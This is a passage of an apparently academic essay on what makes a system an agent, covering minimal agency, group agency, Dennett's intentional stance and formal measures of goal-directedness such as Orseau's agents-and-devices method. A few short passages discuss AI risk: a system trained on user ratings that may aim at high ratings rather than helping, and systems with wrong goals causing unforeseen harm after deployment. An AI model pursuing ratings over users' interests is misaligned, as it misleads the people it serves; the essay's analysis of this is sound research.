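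Defenders of the standard theory can accept that the spider is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the theory as an account of one important kind of agency, intentional agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds. In skilled activities such as improvising jazz, people seem to act well without thinking about each move. Defenders reply that the theory never required conscious deliberation, and that the musician's longer-term intentions still shape the performance. This reply is plausible for musicians but doesn't explain what makes a spider an agent. If simpler agents exist, intentions cannot be what makes something an agent, and we need another account of what does. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

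### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the best-known attempt to define agency starting from its simplest cases. It begins with a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and draws three conditions from that description.

**Individuality** requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. We can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but we draw that boundary for our own convenience. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

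**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that this can't simply mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. They see a similar problem with using statistics to tell whether the system is influencing its environment or the reverse, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start.

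Their answer is that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions on their interaction, then each side affects the other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q) and dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

These equations treat the two sides alike. A further equation does not:

Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

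For some period, the system's own state changes p. The diver's muscles end contact with the ground and begin a free fall, which gravity and air then govern. When someone slips, nothing in their own state causes this change.

The **normativity** condition requires the system itself to generate a norm that its activity can meet or fail to meet. A planet does not satisfy this condition because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Parkinson's tremors are produced by a genuine individual's own muscles, but they are not actions because they are not directed at anything.

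A bacterium swimming towards sugar can satisfy all three conditions. It makes its own membrane. It changes direction by altering the rotation of its flagella, the threads that propel it. And it needs sugar to keep producing its own parts, so the norm comes from its own way of staying alive. The definition applies to one interaction at a time, so whether the bacterium counts as an agent depends on what it is doing. A cell isn't acting when water seeps through its membrane by osmosis, even if it benefits, and neither is a kitten when its mother warms it.

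Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions rule out thermostats, although they don't discuss them. A thermostat may well be a source of activity, since its switch changes how the room exchanges heat. But its owner chose the target of 20 degrees, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays at 10. Its parts also don't keep each other going. A thermostat left in a drawer for a year is still a thermostat, whereas the chemical reactions in a cell run down when separated from one another. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a related point by comparing a thermostat and a cell with a flame and a hurricane. All four can remain stable, but for different reasons, and if any stable state that an observer picks out counts as a goal, the concept of agency no longer distinguishes much.

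The thermostat therefore barely meets the consequence-based definition but is not a minimal agent. Both definitions depend on what behaviour brings about, but minimal agency also requires that the result help to sustain the system. This requirement resembles Bedau's proposal that the outcome must be good for the system. Like the thermostat, the frozen chess program is not a minimal agent, because winning does nothing to keep the program in existence.

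### Whose norms, and who decides?

This definition may be too strict. The pedestrian's body maintains itself, but crossing a street to greet a friend doesn't obviously help it to do so. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that metabolism is only one example of a process that sustains itself. Habits, patterns of brain activity and social roles can also persist through the behaviour they produce. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly places particular goals within a network of interests and plans that ultimately rest on preserving our identity. The definition then covers the pedestrian, as well as a smoker whose habit sustains itself but is bad for the smoker. However, the condition becomes hard to fail, at least for people, because almost anything someone does will help to maintain some habit or relationship.

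The wording also makes it hard to account for failed actions. The definition counts a change as adaptive if the change "contributes to the maintenance" of some of the system's processes. Read literally, this implies that a bacterium isn't acting when it swims towards a chemical that resembles sugar but cannot feed it. Replacing "contributes" with "tends to contribute", as Wright would, seems an easy fix.

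Reflexes are harder to classify. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the organism is in, acts as an outside constraint on the organism. Suppose a bacterium's chemical sensor controlled its flagella in the same way whether it was starving or well fed. The sensor would be rather like a thermostat inside a cell, and the bacterium would no longer be a clear case of agency. This is why their example specifies swimming that depends on the bacterium's metabolism. They don't settle the status of useful reflexes, so Frankfurt's puzzle about the pupils remains open.

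Another objection is that observers do decide what counts as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split the definition into four conditions and argue that each depends on an arbitrary choice of what they call a reference frame. For example, we can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several places, or say that a broken one that always gives the same output has that output as its goal. A system that follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule does.

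The argument about goals does not seem to refute minimal agency, because it concerns goals that we infer from a system's outputs. Whether a cell falls apart without sugar does not depend on how we describe its outputs. The argument is a stronger objection to interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a change in the conditions or as part of the ordinary interaction.

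The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency on this view. *Defining Agency* excludes them because of how people have built them, not because they are artificial. It rules out systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside, but it says that agency does not require life, and suggests building robots whose behaviour sustains their own organisation.

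### Can a firm have a mind of its own?

It is unclear who would have a firm's intentions. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. For them, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on the two together. This is close to the standard theory, but it doesn't require the states to be in a single brain.

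A natural suggestion is that the firm believes whatever most of its directors believe. List and Pettit show why this fails. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should raise its price if its customers will stay *and* its rivals will keep their prices, and not otherwise. They vote like this:

| | Will customers stay? | Will rivals keep their prices? | Raise the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
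| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For linked questions like these, no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

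The firm can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving its decision from the results. It will then raise its price, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The firm's view on a question may therefore differ from the view of most of its members.

A sceptic can say that the directors still did all the thinking, including choosing the procedure. List and Pettit agree that everything the firm does depends on its members, but they argue that we can't predict its next decision by counting the directors' opinions on the new question. We need to know what the firm has already committed itself to. This seems right for firms that have such procedures. It doesn't apply to a shop that adds 40 per cent to every cost because earlier owners found that this made money, but where nobody now knows the reason. The shop's rule persists because it worked, so it passes the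 consequence-based test, but the shop has no view about profit.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk takes the opposite approach to groups, arguing that only accounts based on self-maintenance can show them to be autonomous agents. The firm looks like a good candidate on such an account, because it uses its revenue to pay the staff and suppliers who produce that revenue, and it closes if the money runs out. The shop with the forgotten rule does this too, so it might count as an agent on Tomczyk's account but not on List and Pettit's.

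### Replacing the threshold with a profile

Some researchers have stopped looking for one property that all agents share. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six properties that a system can have to different degrees. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, list seven. The lists overlap, though similar names can hide different requirements:

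| What the property concerns | Ngo | Dung | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing outcomes | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making |
| Looking ahead | Planning, scale | Planning | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Adjusting to change | Flexibility | Part of autonomy | Learning |
| Doing without help | – | Autonomy, efficacy | Autonomy |
| Awareness of self or reasons | Self-awareness | Intentionality | Part of representation |
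| Working as a unit | Coherence | – | – |

Ngo's consequentialism means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes, and scale means caring about effects that are large or far in the future. He was interested in which AI systems might seek power, so he separated the objective a system was selected to do well at from any goal of its own. A trained chess program that plays well without looking ahead meets the consequence-based definition, but for Ngo it would be competent at what its designers wanted without having winning as its own goal. He thought that a calculator probably has none of the six properties, and that a satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around traffic.

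Dung counts a system as an agent if it has at least minimal goal-directedness, meaning there are states it seeks in many kinds of situation and maintains when something disturbs them. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, and neither does a robot that chooses its movements at random, even though it moves without help. The other dimensions describe what kind of agent a system is. Autonomy is the ability to start and direct behaviour without outside intervention, and efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Intentionality corresponds roughly to the standard theory. Dung proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them, but he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify.

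Dung's threshold answers the objection that a profile avoids the question, but it makes the definition depend on a Dennett-style test of whether ascribing goals is useful. The profile also lets us compare agents. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may beat the mouse on planning, but the mouse can get around in the physical world, so neither has more agency overall.

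Chai and Railton compare degrees of agency instead of looking for a canonical definition. They give a motion-sensitive light switch only the most basic form, because it starts a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has somewhat more, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. They say that the behaviour of the larva and the robot, unlike that of a grain of sand in a current, is best explained as organised around accomplishing a task. This is very close to a consequence-based explanation, but they also count learning from the difference between expected and actual results towards agency. The frozen chess program therefore has a lower agency profile than it had during training, because it no longer learns, although it passes the consequence-based test just as easily.

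These profiles make it harder to tell whether more capable agents reach their goals more reliably. Planning further ahead, adapting to change and acting without help all tend to make a system better at reaching its goals. If they also make it more of an agent, then agency and success go together partly by definition. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. Yet when such a person spells out a request by looking at letters, they may be pursuing their goal as firmly as anyone who asks aloud.

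## Is an agent whatever we can predict by treating it as having beliefs and goals?

If a person with locked-in syndrome wants water, we can guess which letters they will look at next without knowing anything about the nerves that move their eyes. We only have to assume that they can spell and will do what gets them the water. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on predictions like this. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent. He was mainly interested in what it takes to be a believer, but some writers on AI risk use his test to define an agent.

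### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. The player could use any of three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, we predict the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle but take far too long. In practice we reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded computer won't reply at all.

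From the *design stance*, we assume that the machine works as its designers intended and ignore what it is made of. Someone with the program can predict the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. We use the same stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

When we take the *intentional stance*, we work out the best move given the rules, the goal of winning and what the computer knows about the position, and we predict that the computer will make it. We have to assume that the design is good and that the machine follows it. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict by following the instructions, so the intentional stance was an opponent's only practical method. Dennett remarks that an opponent can always refuse to use it, but will then lose to the computer.

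Each stance takes less work to use than the one before because it assumes more. The stances are compatible, and a player, a programmer and a repairer can each use a different one on the same computer. But if a wire has burnt out, the computer may not make the best move, as the player expects it to, and the physical stance gives the right prediction.

### How to make an intentional prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the method in four steps:

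1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

In step 2, we start with every truth that matters to the system's interests and it has had a chance to learn. In step 3, when the system is a person, we start with survival, food, comfort and the other things almost everyone wants.

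Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we predict that it will go to the hole on the right, even if we know nothing about its training.

If the mouse goes left, we have to revise something. Dennett says we first question what the system knows (perhaps the mouse didn't see the cat) or how much it wants each thing, and give up on its rationality only as a last resort. A stubborn observer could explain away any failed prediction this way, but the excuses soon become absurd. His example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and who then has to explain why she thought so.

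Intentional predictions often leave out detail. In a typical chess position, they reduce the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. We can rarely predict exactly what a trader will buy today, though we may be able to predict some things the trader won't buy. Dennett considers this an advantage, because predictions that don't depend on details can form long chains. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, we could predict that the president would suspend him, journalists would write about it and readers would send letters to the editor, though no physicist could calculate any of this.

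Dennett also gives a counterexample to his own test. A lectern in a lecture hall behaves as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and invented the beliefs to match. A genuine intentional system has to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from this stance, so we must be able to use it to predict a lot that we didn't already know. The rock in the pipe fails for the same reason.

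### What the Martians would miss

This answer seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its design, so the intentional stance gives her nothing new. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to us. They can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and predict share prices days ahead without thinking about what anybody wants. If belief depends on the stance being useful, we would apparently have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

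Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with other movements and other words, or a colleague could have placed it for him, and the market would have carried on in much the same way. The Martians don't see that all these events are ways of ordering 500 shares.

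In another example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. She says, "Oh, hello dear", asks whether the caller is bringing his boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human had none of this information.

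The Martians could rerun their calculation with different finger movements and find that the order still goes through. But this would give them a long list of separate results, without the generalisation that covers the whole list. They don't need that generalisation to predict anything; Dennett claims only that it is true.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this claim more precise by asking how briefly we can describe something. Consider a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. We can describe any such picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, we can describe the picture with a short rule instead.

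Suppose noise flips nine of the dots. We can send the rule and then the position of each exception. Each position takes 10 bits, so the exceptions take 90, and we still save most of the 900 bits. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, even the best code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. Once noise is as likely to flip a dot as to leave it alone, no code is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, so there is no longer a pattern.

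On this account, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone finds that description. Observers differ in which patterns they notice, but noticing a pattern doesn't create it. A real pattern can have exceptions, which matters for beliefs and desires because nobody is perfectly rational.

Dennett applies this to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Some arrangements of cells move across the grid and interact, and mathematicians have proved that they could be used to build a complete computer. This computer could play chess against itself. It would need about ten trillion cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three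 kilometres wide.

Anyone can predict what this machine will do from the rule for cells, but only by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows that it plays chess can instead look for White's best move and expect the machine to make it. That prediction might fail, because the chess program may be weak or stray cells may drift in and damage the machine, but it takes far less work. The Martians would save work in the same way if they predicted people by their beliefs and desires.

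The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, somewhat like sentences in a private language. Dennett disagrees. He thinks selection can produce rational behaviour without the principles of rationality being stated anywhere in the brain, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird states them. He doesn't deny that brains may contain such sentences, but his definition doesn't require them.

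### Block's lookup table

The definition puts no direct requirement on what happens inside a system, which leaves it open to an objection from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently.

His example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine sounds like an ordinary person, though it only searches a list.

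Unlike the lookup table for noughts and crosses, Block's machine could cope if someone reversed the rules of a game, because its list includes conversations in which the judge proposes a game and changes the rules halfway through. So for an hour, we can use the intentional stance to predict the machine as well as we can predict a person.

Nobody could build the machine. If the judge had 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, the list would need 10⁹⁰ entries after thirty turns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett points out that even small increases in what a system has to handle can multiply its internal complexity, so a finite brain that copes with new words and tasks must use compact principles that it can extend. So in practice, varied and sensible behaviour is strong evidence that a system is doing more than looking up answers. This doesn't refute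 Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One could defend this by noting that the programmers finished the list before the conversation began, so the machine cannot comment on today's news or a noise in the street, and after an hour it has nothing left to say. Block could add entries for the news and the noise, but the machine is already impossible to build, and each addition would make it bigger.

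The example seems less damaging to a definition of agency than to a definition of intelligence. Treating the machine as an agent works because its programmers chose every reply for being sensible. They did the reasoning in advance, much as most of the computation behind the frozen chess program's moves happened during training. But we can't tell from the stance whether a system is reasoning now or replaying the results of earlier reasoning. That difference matters for predicting what will happen in the second hour, even if it doesn't matter for predicting the machine's next reply.

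### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Critics also complain that Dennett attributes beliefs too readily. He says that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough, and he also applies the stance to clams and apple trees.

His defence is that a thermostat's beliefs are as limited as its connections to the world. If we connected the same device to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank, and with other connections it could control the speed of a train. So it has no concept of heat, and can believe at most that there is too much or too little of something.

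Dennett then imagines improving the device. We give it an eye that can spot people shivering, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it choose the fuel and buy from the cheapest dealer. Each improvement makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, until we can hardly interpret its internal states as about anything else. He sees no point in this process where real belief begins.

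This shows how belief could be a matter of degree, but it doesn't show that the simplest thermostat has any. Comparing the lengths of descriptions suggests, more plausibly, that it has none. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder" is no shorter than "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees", and it predicts nothing more. For the chess computer, though, "it wants to win" replaces thousands of lines of program. This comparison doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so it also avoids a result that Dennett finds intolerable, that something could be a believer to one person but not to a cleverer one.

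### Unfamiliar systems and new situations

The method works well for people because we already know roughly what people want. Richard Ngo argues that this limits its use for AI. We can guess the goals of a thermostat or a mouse, but a neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers may have goals we wouldn't think of. We don't know how far our ideas about human goals apply to such a system, and Ngo thinks we should be able to work this out from a theory of agency.

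Dennett has a partial answer. Suppose we land on a distant planet and find creatures unlike anything on Earth. If natural selection has shaped them, their behaviour should mostly help them survive and reproduce. We can study the dangers and resources around them, work out which goals and information would be useful to them, and start predicting what they will do.

Training could give us similar clues about an AI system. But we learn directly from training only what the system was selected to do well, which may differ from any goal of its own. For example, a program trained on users' ratings might aim to help the users or to get high ratings, and both goals predict the same behaviour as long as users can recognise good help. Knowing the training narrows down the possible goals but may leave more than one.

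Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a related problem about new situations. Many arguments for AI risk claim that a system will cause a kind of harm after deployment that nobody saw it cause before, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" just means that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour well, all the evidence that it is an agent comes from situations in which it caused no such harm. Shah asks why we should expect the stance to keep working in a situation where it predicts catastrophe. He thinks the argument needs something else, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or of what kinds of solution its training tends to produce.

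A defender can reply that Dennett asks for reliable prediction, not just a summary of past behaviour, so a system whose apparent goals vanish in new situations was never a good example of an agent. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it doesn't answer Shah, because we need a reason to trust untested predictions to know that a system meets this stricter standard.

Dennett recognises that predicting a system and explaining why the prediction works are separate tasks. An engineer can explain why it works for a thermostat by describing the parts. For people, one answer is that evolution designed us to be rational, which he calls true but "strikingly uninformative". A more useful answer would describe the machinery in our heads, but he says we don't have that description. Shah needs this kind of answer for AI systems. The stance can still serve as a definition of agency despite his objection,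 but the objection shows that calling a system an agent in this sense doesn't explain what it will do next.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Ten years later he wanted to discourage the idea that whether something has beliefs depends on the observer. He argued that we can choose whether to treat something as having beliefs and goals, but how well this works is an objective fact.

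Abel and colleagues defend a stronger kind of dependence. They think whether a system meets each condition for minimal agency depends on our choice of reference frame, and they give a different reason for each condition.

**Boundary.** We may treat a stick someone is using as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. We can also draw the boundary of a learning program in several places. It might include the whole neural network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones belonging to the environment. Where we draw the boundary can change which policy is best. But this dependence seems harmless, because moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about. Abel and colleagues accept that readers may see the boundary as a special case, and say their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

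**Source of action.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own fall. If we try to make this distinction exact with a causal model, the answer depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. For instance, in a model with only the room's temperature, the thermostat and the heater, the decision to heat the room seems to start with the thermostat. If we add the owner who chose 20 degrees, the thermostat looks more like a means of carrying out the owner's decision. We can't choose variables completely freely, because a model that leaves out the wrong one will make false predictions about what happens when someone intervenes, but more than one good model may remain.

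The argument is most convincing for goals. We can invent a goal to fit any behaviour. For example, if we assign a utility of zero to every outcome, whatever a system does is optimal. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether the goal is useful for prediction. Abel and colleagues say that any such principle comes from us, not from the system.

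**Adaptation.** Abel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that we can count any policy as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we decide are meaningful. But the disagreement disappears once we say which kind of adaptation we mean. For example, the frozen chess program adapts from move to move but doesn't learn from previous games.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They don't define reference frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one.

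Their argument shows that agency is relative to a frame, but it doesn't follow that agency is arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both descriptions are objectively true, and we can convert between them using rules from physics. The comparison is limited because nobody has supplied similar rules for converting between frames of agency.

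Some frames are also better than others. If a broken thermostat always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, calling that its goal adds nothing to the description. A working thermostat heats a room at 15 degrees and stops heating one at 25, so describing it as having a goal at least connects two different actions. A frame that gives both devices goals in the same sense hides this difference. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. By that standard, it is hard to think of a good frame in which the rock is an agent or the pedestrian isn't one. The choice of frame matters mostly for borderline cases like the thermostat.

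Choosing frames in this way doesn't settle every question about goals. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Their predictions usually agree, and when they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Each dismisses his own failures as noise. If neither theory does better in the long run, Dennett says both patterns are real and no deeper fact determines which beliefs Ella has. He accepts that the observers' choice of theory may depend on practical matters, such as how much accuracy they would give up for simplicity. This leaves some of Ella's goals undetermined, but Brown and Jones both treat her as an agent.

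### Prediction and consequences compared

The intentional stance and a consequence-based explanation usually apply to the same systems. Selection, learning and design all favour behaviour because of its effects, and behaviour shaped this way tends to look like the rational pursuit of a goal. Dennett relies on this connection when he says that evolution makes it a safe bet to use the stance on people. The table gives the verdicts for the six test cases and for two cases where the accounts' verdicts differ.

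| Case | Does the intentional stance help us predict it? | Do consequences explain what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | No |
| Thermostat | Barely, since its two rules work just as well | Barely |
| Frozen chess program | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes |
| Firm that responds to its customers | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian | Yes, until the cargo door falls | Yes |
| Lightning | A little | No |
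| Shop with a forgotten pricing rule | Only while conditions stay the same | Yes |

The lightning example comes from an electrician who told Dennett how to protect his water pump. He said lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, so the answer was to make a better path more obvious. This is good advice, but the electrical forces along the way explain where lightning goes, and they would do so even if it never reached the ground. The explanation doesn't depend on whether similar paths have tended to lead there.

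The shop that adds 40 per cent to every cost is the opposite case. A consequence of its prices explains why it charges them, but if we treat the shop as wanting profit and knowing its customers, we will wrongly predict that it will cut prices when they become poorer.

A metal ball that someone steers with a hidden magnet is a problem for both accounts. An observer who can see only the ball might predict it very well by assuming that it wants to reach the edge of the table. The consequences of the ball's movements also explain why they happen, because the person moves the magnet to get the ball there. The goal belongs to the person, but neither account implies this unless we first decide whether to judge the ball alone or the ball and the person together.

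Dennett might object that this comparison separates prediction from causation too sharply, because he thinks anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause. His example is a restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch". It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing the lettering would matter much less than changing the meaning. The sign makes people believe lunch is free, and that belief brings them in. The example is convincing, but the evidence comes from changing the sign and seeing what happens to the crowd. Someone who had only watched one sign outside one restaurant could predict the crowd without knowing whether the sign's meaning or its colour attracted people.

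The accounts also differ over clumsy agents. A beginner at chess makes moves in order to win, so the moves' expected consequences explain them, but predicting that the beginner will make the best move will often be wrong. Dennett tells us to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards. The further we revise, the less we can predict about the next move from the goal of winning. His test therefore favours competent systems, and a stronger player will usually count as a clearer case of an agent than a beginner who is trying just as hard to win.

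## How can we measure whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour?

The goal of winning predicts a chess master's moves better than a beginner's. To measure how much better, we need to score goals by how well they predict behaviour. Any such score has to deal with the *triviality problem*: whatever a system does, some utility function makes that behaviour optimal.

Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can describe any behaviour if the utility function may refer to the system's whole history of actions. For example, the function could reward exactly what the system did and nothing else. But this goal takes as long to state as the behaviour itself, and we could only write it down after the system has acted.

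A goal can also be trivial because it ranks all outcomes equally. Every behaviour is consistent with such a goal, so the goal gives us no reason to expect one action rather than another.

A useful measure has to limit which goals it includes, or how much weight each one gets. We could give a goal less weight the longer it takes to describe. We could let utility depend only on things other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Or we could favour utility functions that reward only a few situations.

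### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) chose to give longer descriptions less weight. They describe a system in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that maps what has happened so far directly to its next output. As an *agent*, it has a utility function and, apart from occasional mistakes, chooses the output that scores highest on it.

Every system can be described both as an agent and as a device, so we have to compare how well the two descriptions work. If we say a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve directly. The thermostat is again a borderline case. For AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, the agent description is far shorter. This is true even for the part that picks moves without searching ahead, which as a device is a huge list of numbers.

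The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each description a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight.
2. Work out how probable each description makes the behaviour we observed.
3. Multiply each probability by its weight, and add up the results separately for all the devices (D) and all the agents (A).
4. Start with even odds between the two kinds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then A / (A + D).

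This deals with both kinds of trivial goal. The goal tailored to fit the behaviour has a long description, so it starts with a tiny weight. The indifferent goal has a short description, but it gives every action the same probability, so it predicts no better than chance.

However, a device description can contain a goal together with a program for working out the best way to reach it. If we penalise descriptions only for length, this program adds a fixed number of bits, so devices can never score much worse than agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But agents would then face no penalty for planning time, and almost everything could look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which gives a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This seems rather arbitrary, and it penalises a real but complicated goal just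 as much as one that somebody invented to fit the behaviour.

Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, more than 10¹⁴ tables are possible. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each kind of description gives to the triangle's path, so lower is better.

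| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

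When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the gap of about 6.9 means the agent description makes its path about 940 times more probable. For the roundabout trip, the ratio is nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon is hard to reach by only reacting to walls. The triangle that changes balloons looks like an agent only if the model allows goals to change. With one fixed goal, its agent score is 92.1, and the device description predicts its path better.

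The method compares only two descriptions, so it can favour one even when both predict poorly. In the last row, Bayes' rule gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but assigning probability ¼ to each of the four moves would score 138.6, which is better than either description.

The experiments also don't test whether the weighting keeps out goals tailored to the behaviour, because Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand. They present devices as a version of Dennett's physical stance, but a table of reactions is closer to his design stance. This matters less, since it is mostly a matter of labels.

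Their model of mistakes is also crude. An agent errs with some fixed probability, and when it does, every wrong action is equally likely. A chess beginner, by contrast, often falls into traps but rarely gives away his queen for nothing. He may also have false beliefs about the position. The general theory allows for agents with false beliefs about their surroundings, but the agents in the experiments have a correct map.

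Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be, so no goal can describe the choice more briefly. And because the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, it may count an accident as an agent. Their example, the rock that happens to fit the pipe, seems weak, since "it stays where it is" is shorter than any goal. A better example would be a program typed at random that happened to play go well.

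### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out devices and compares a goal's predictions with random guessing. Its measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

Their mouse has no ice to slip on. It starts in the middle and sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely, and it then moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this mouse, we go through these steps:

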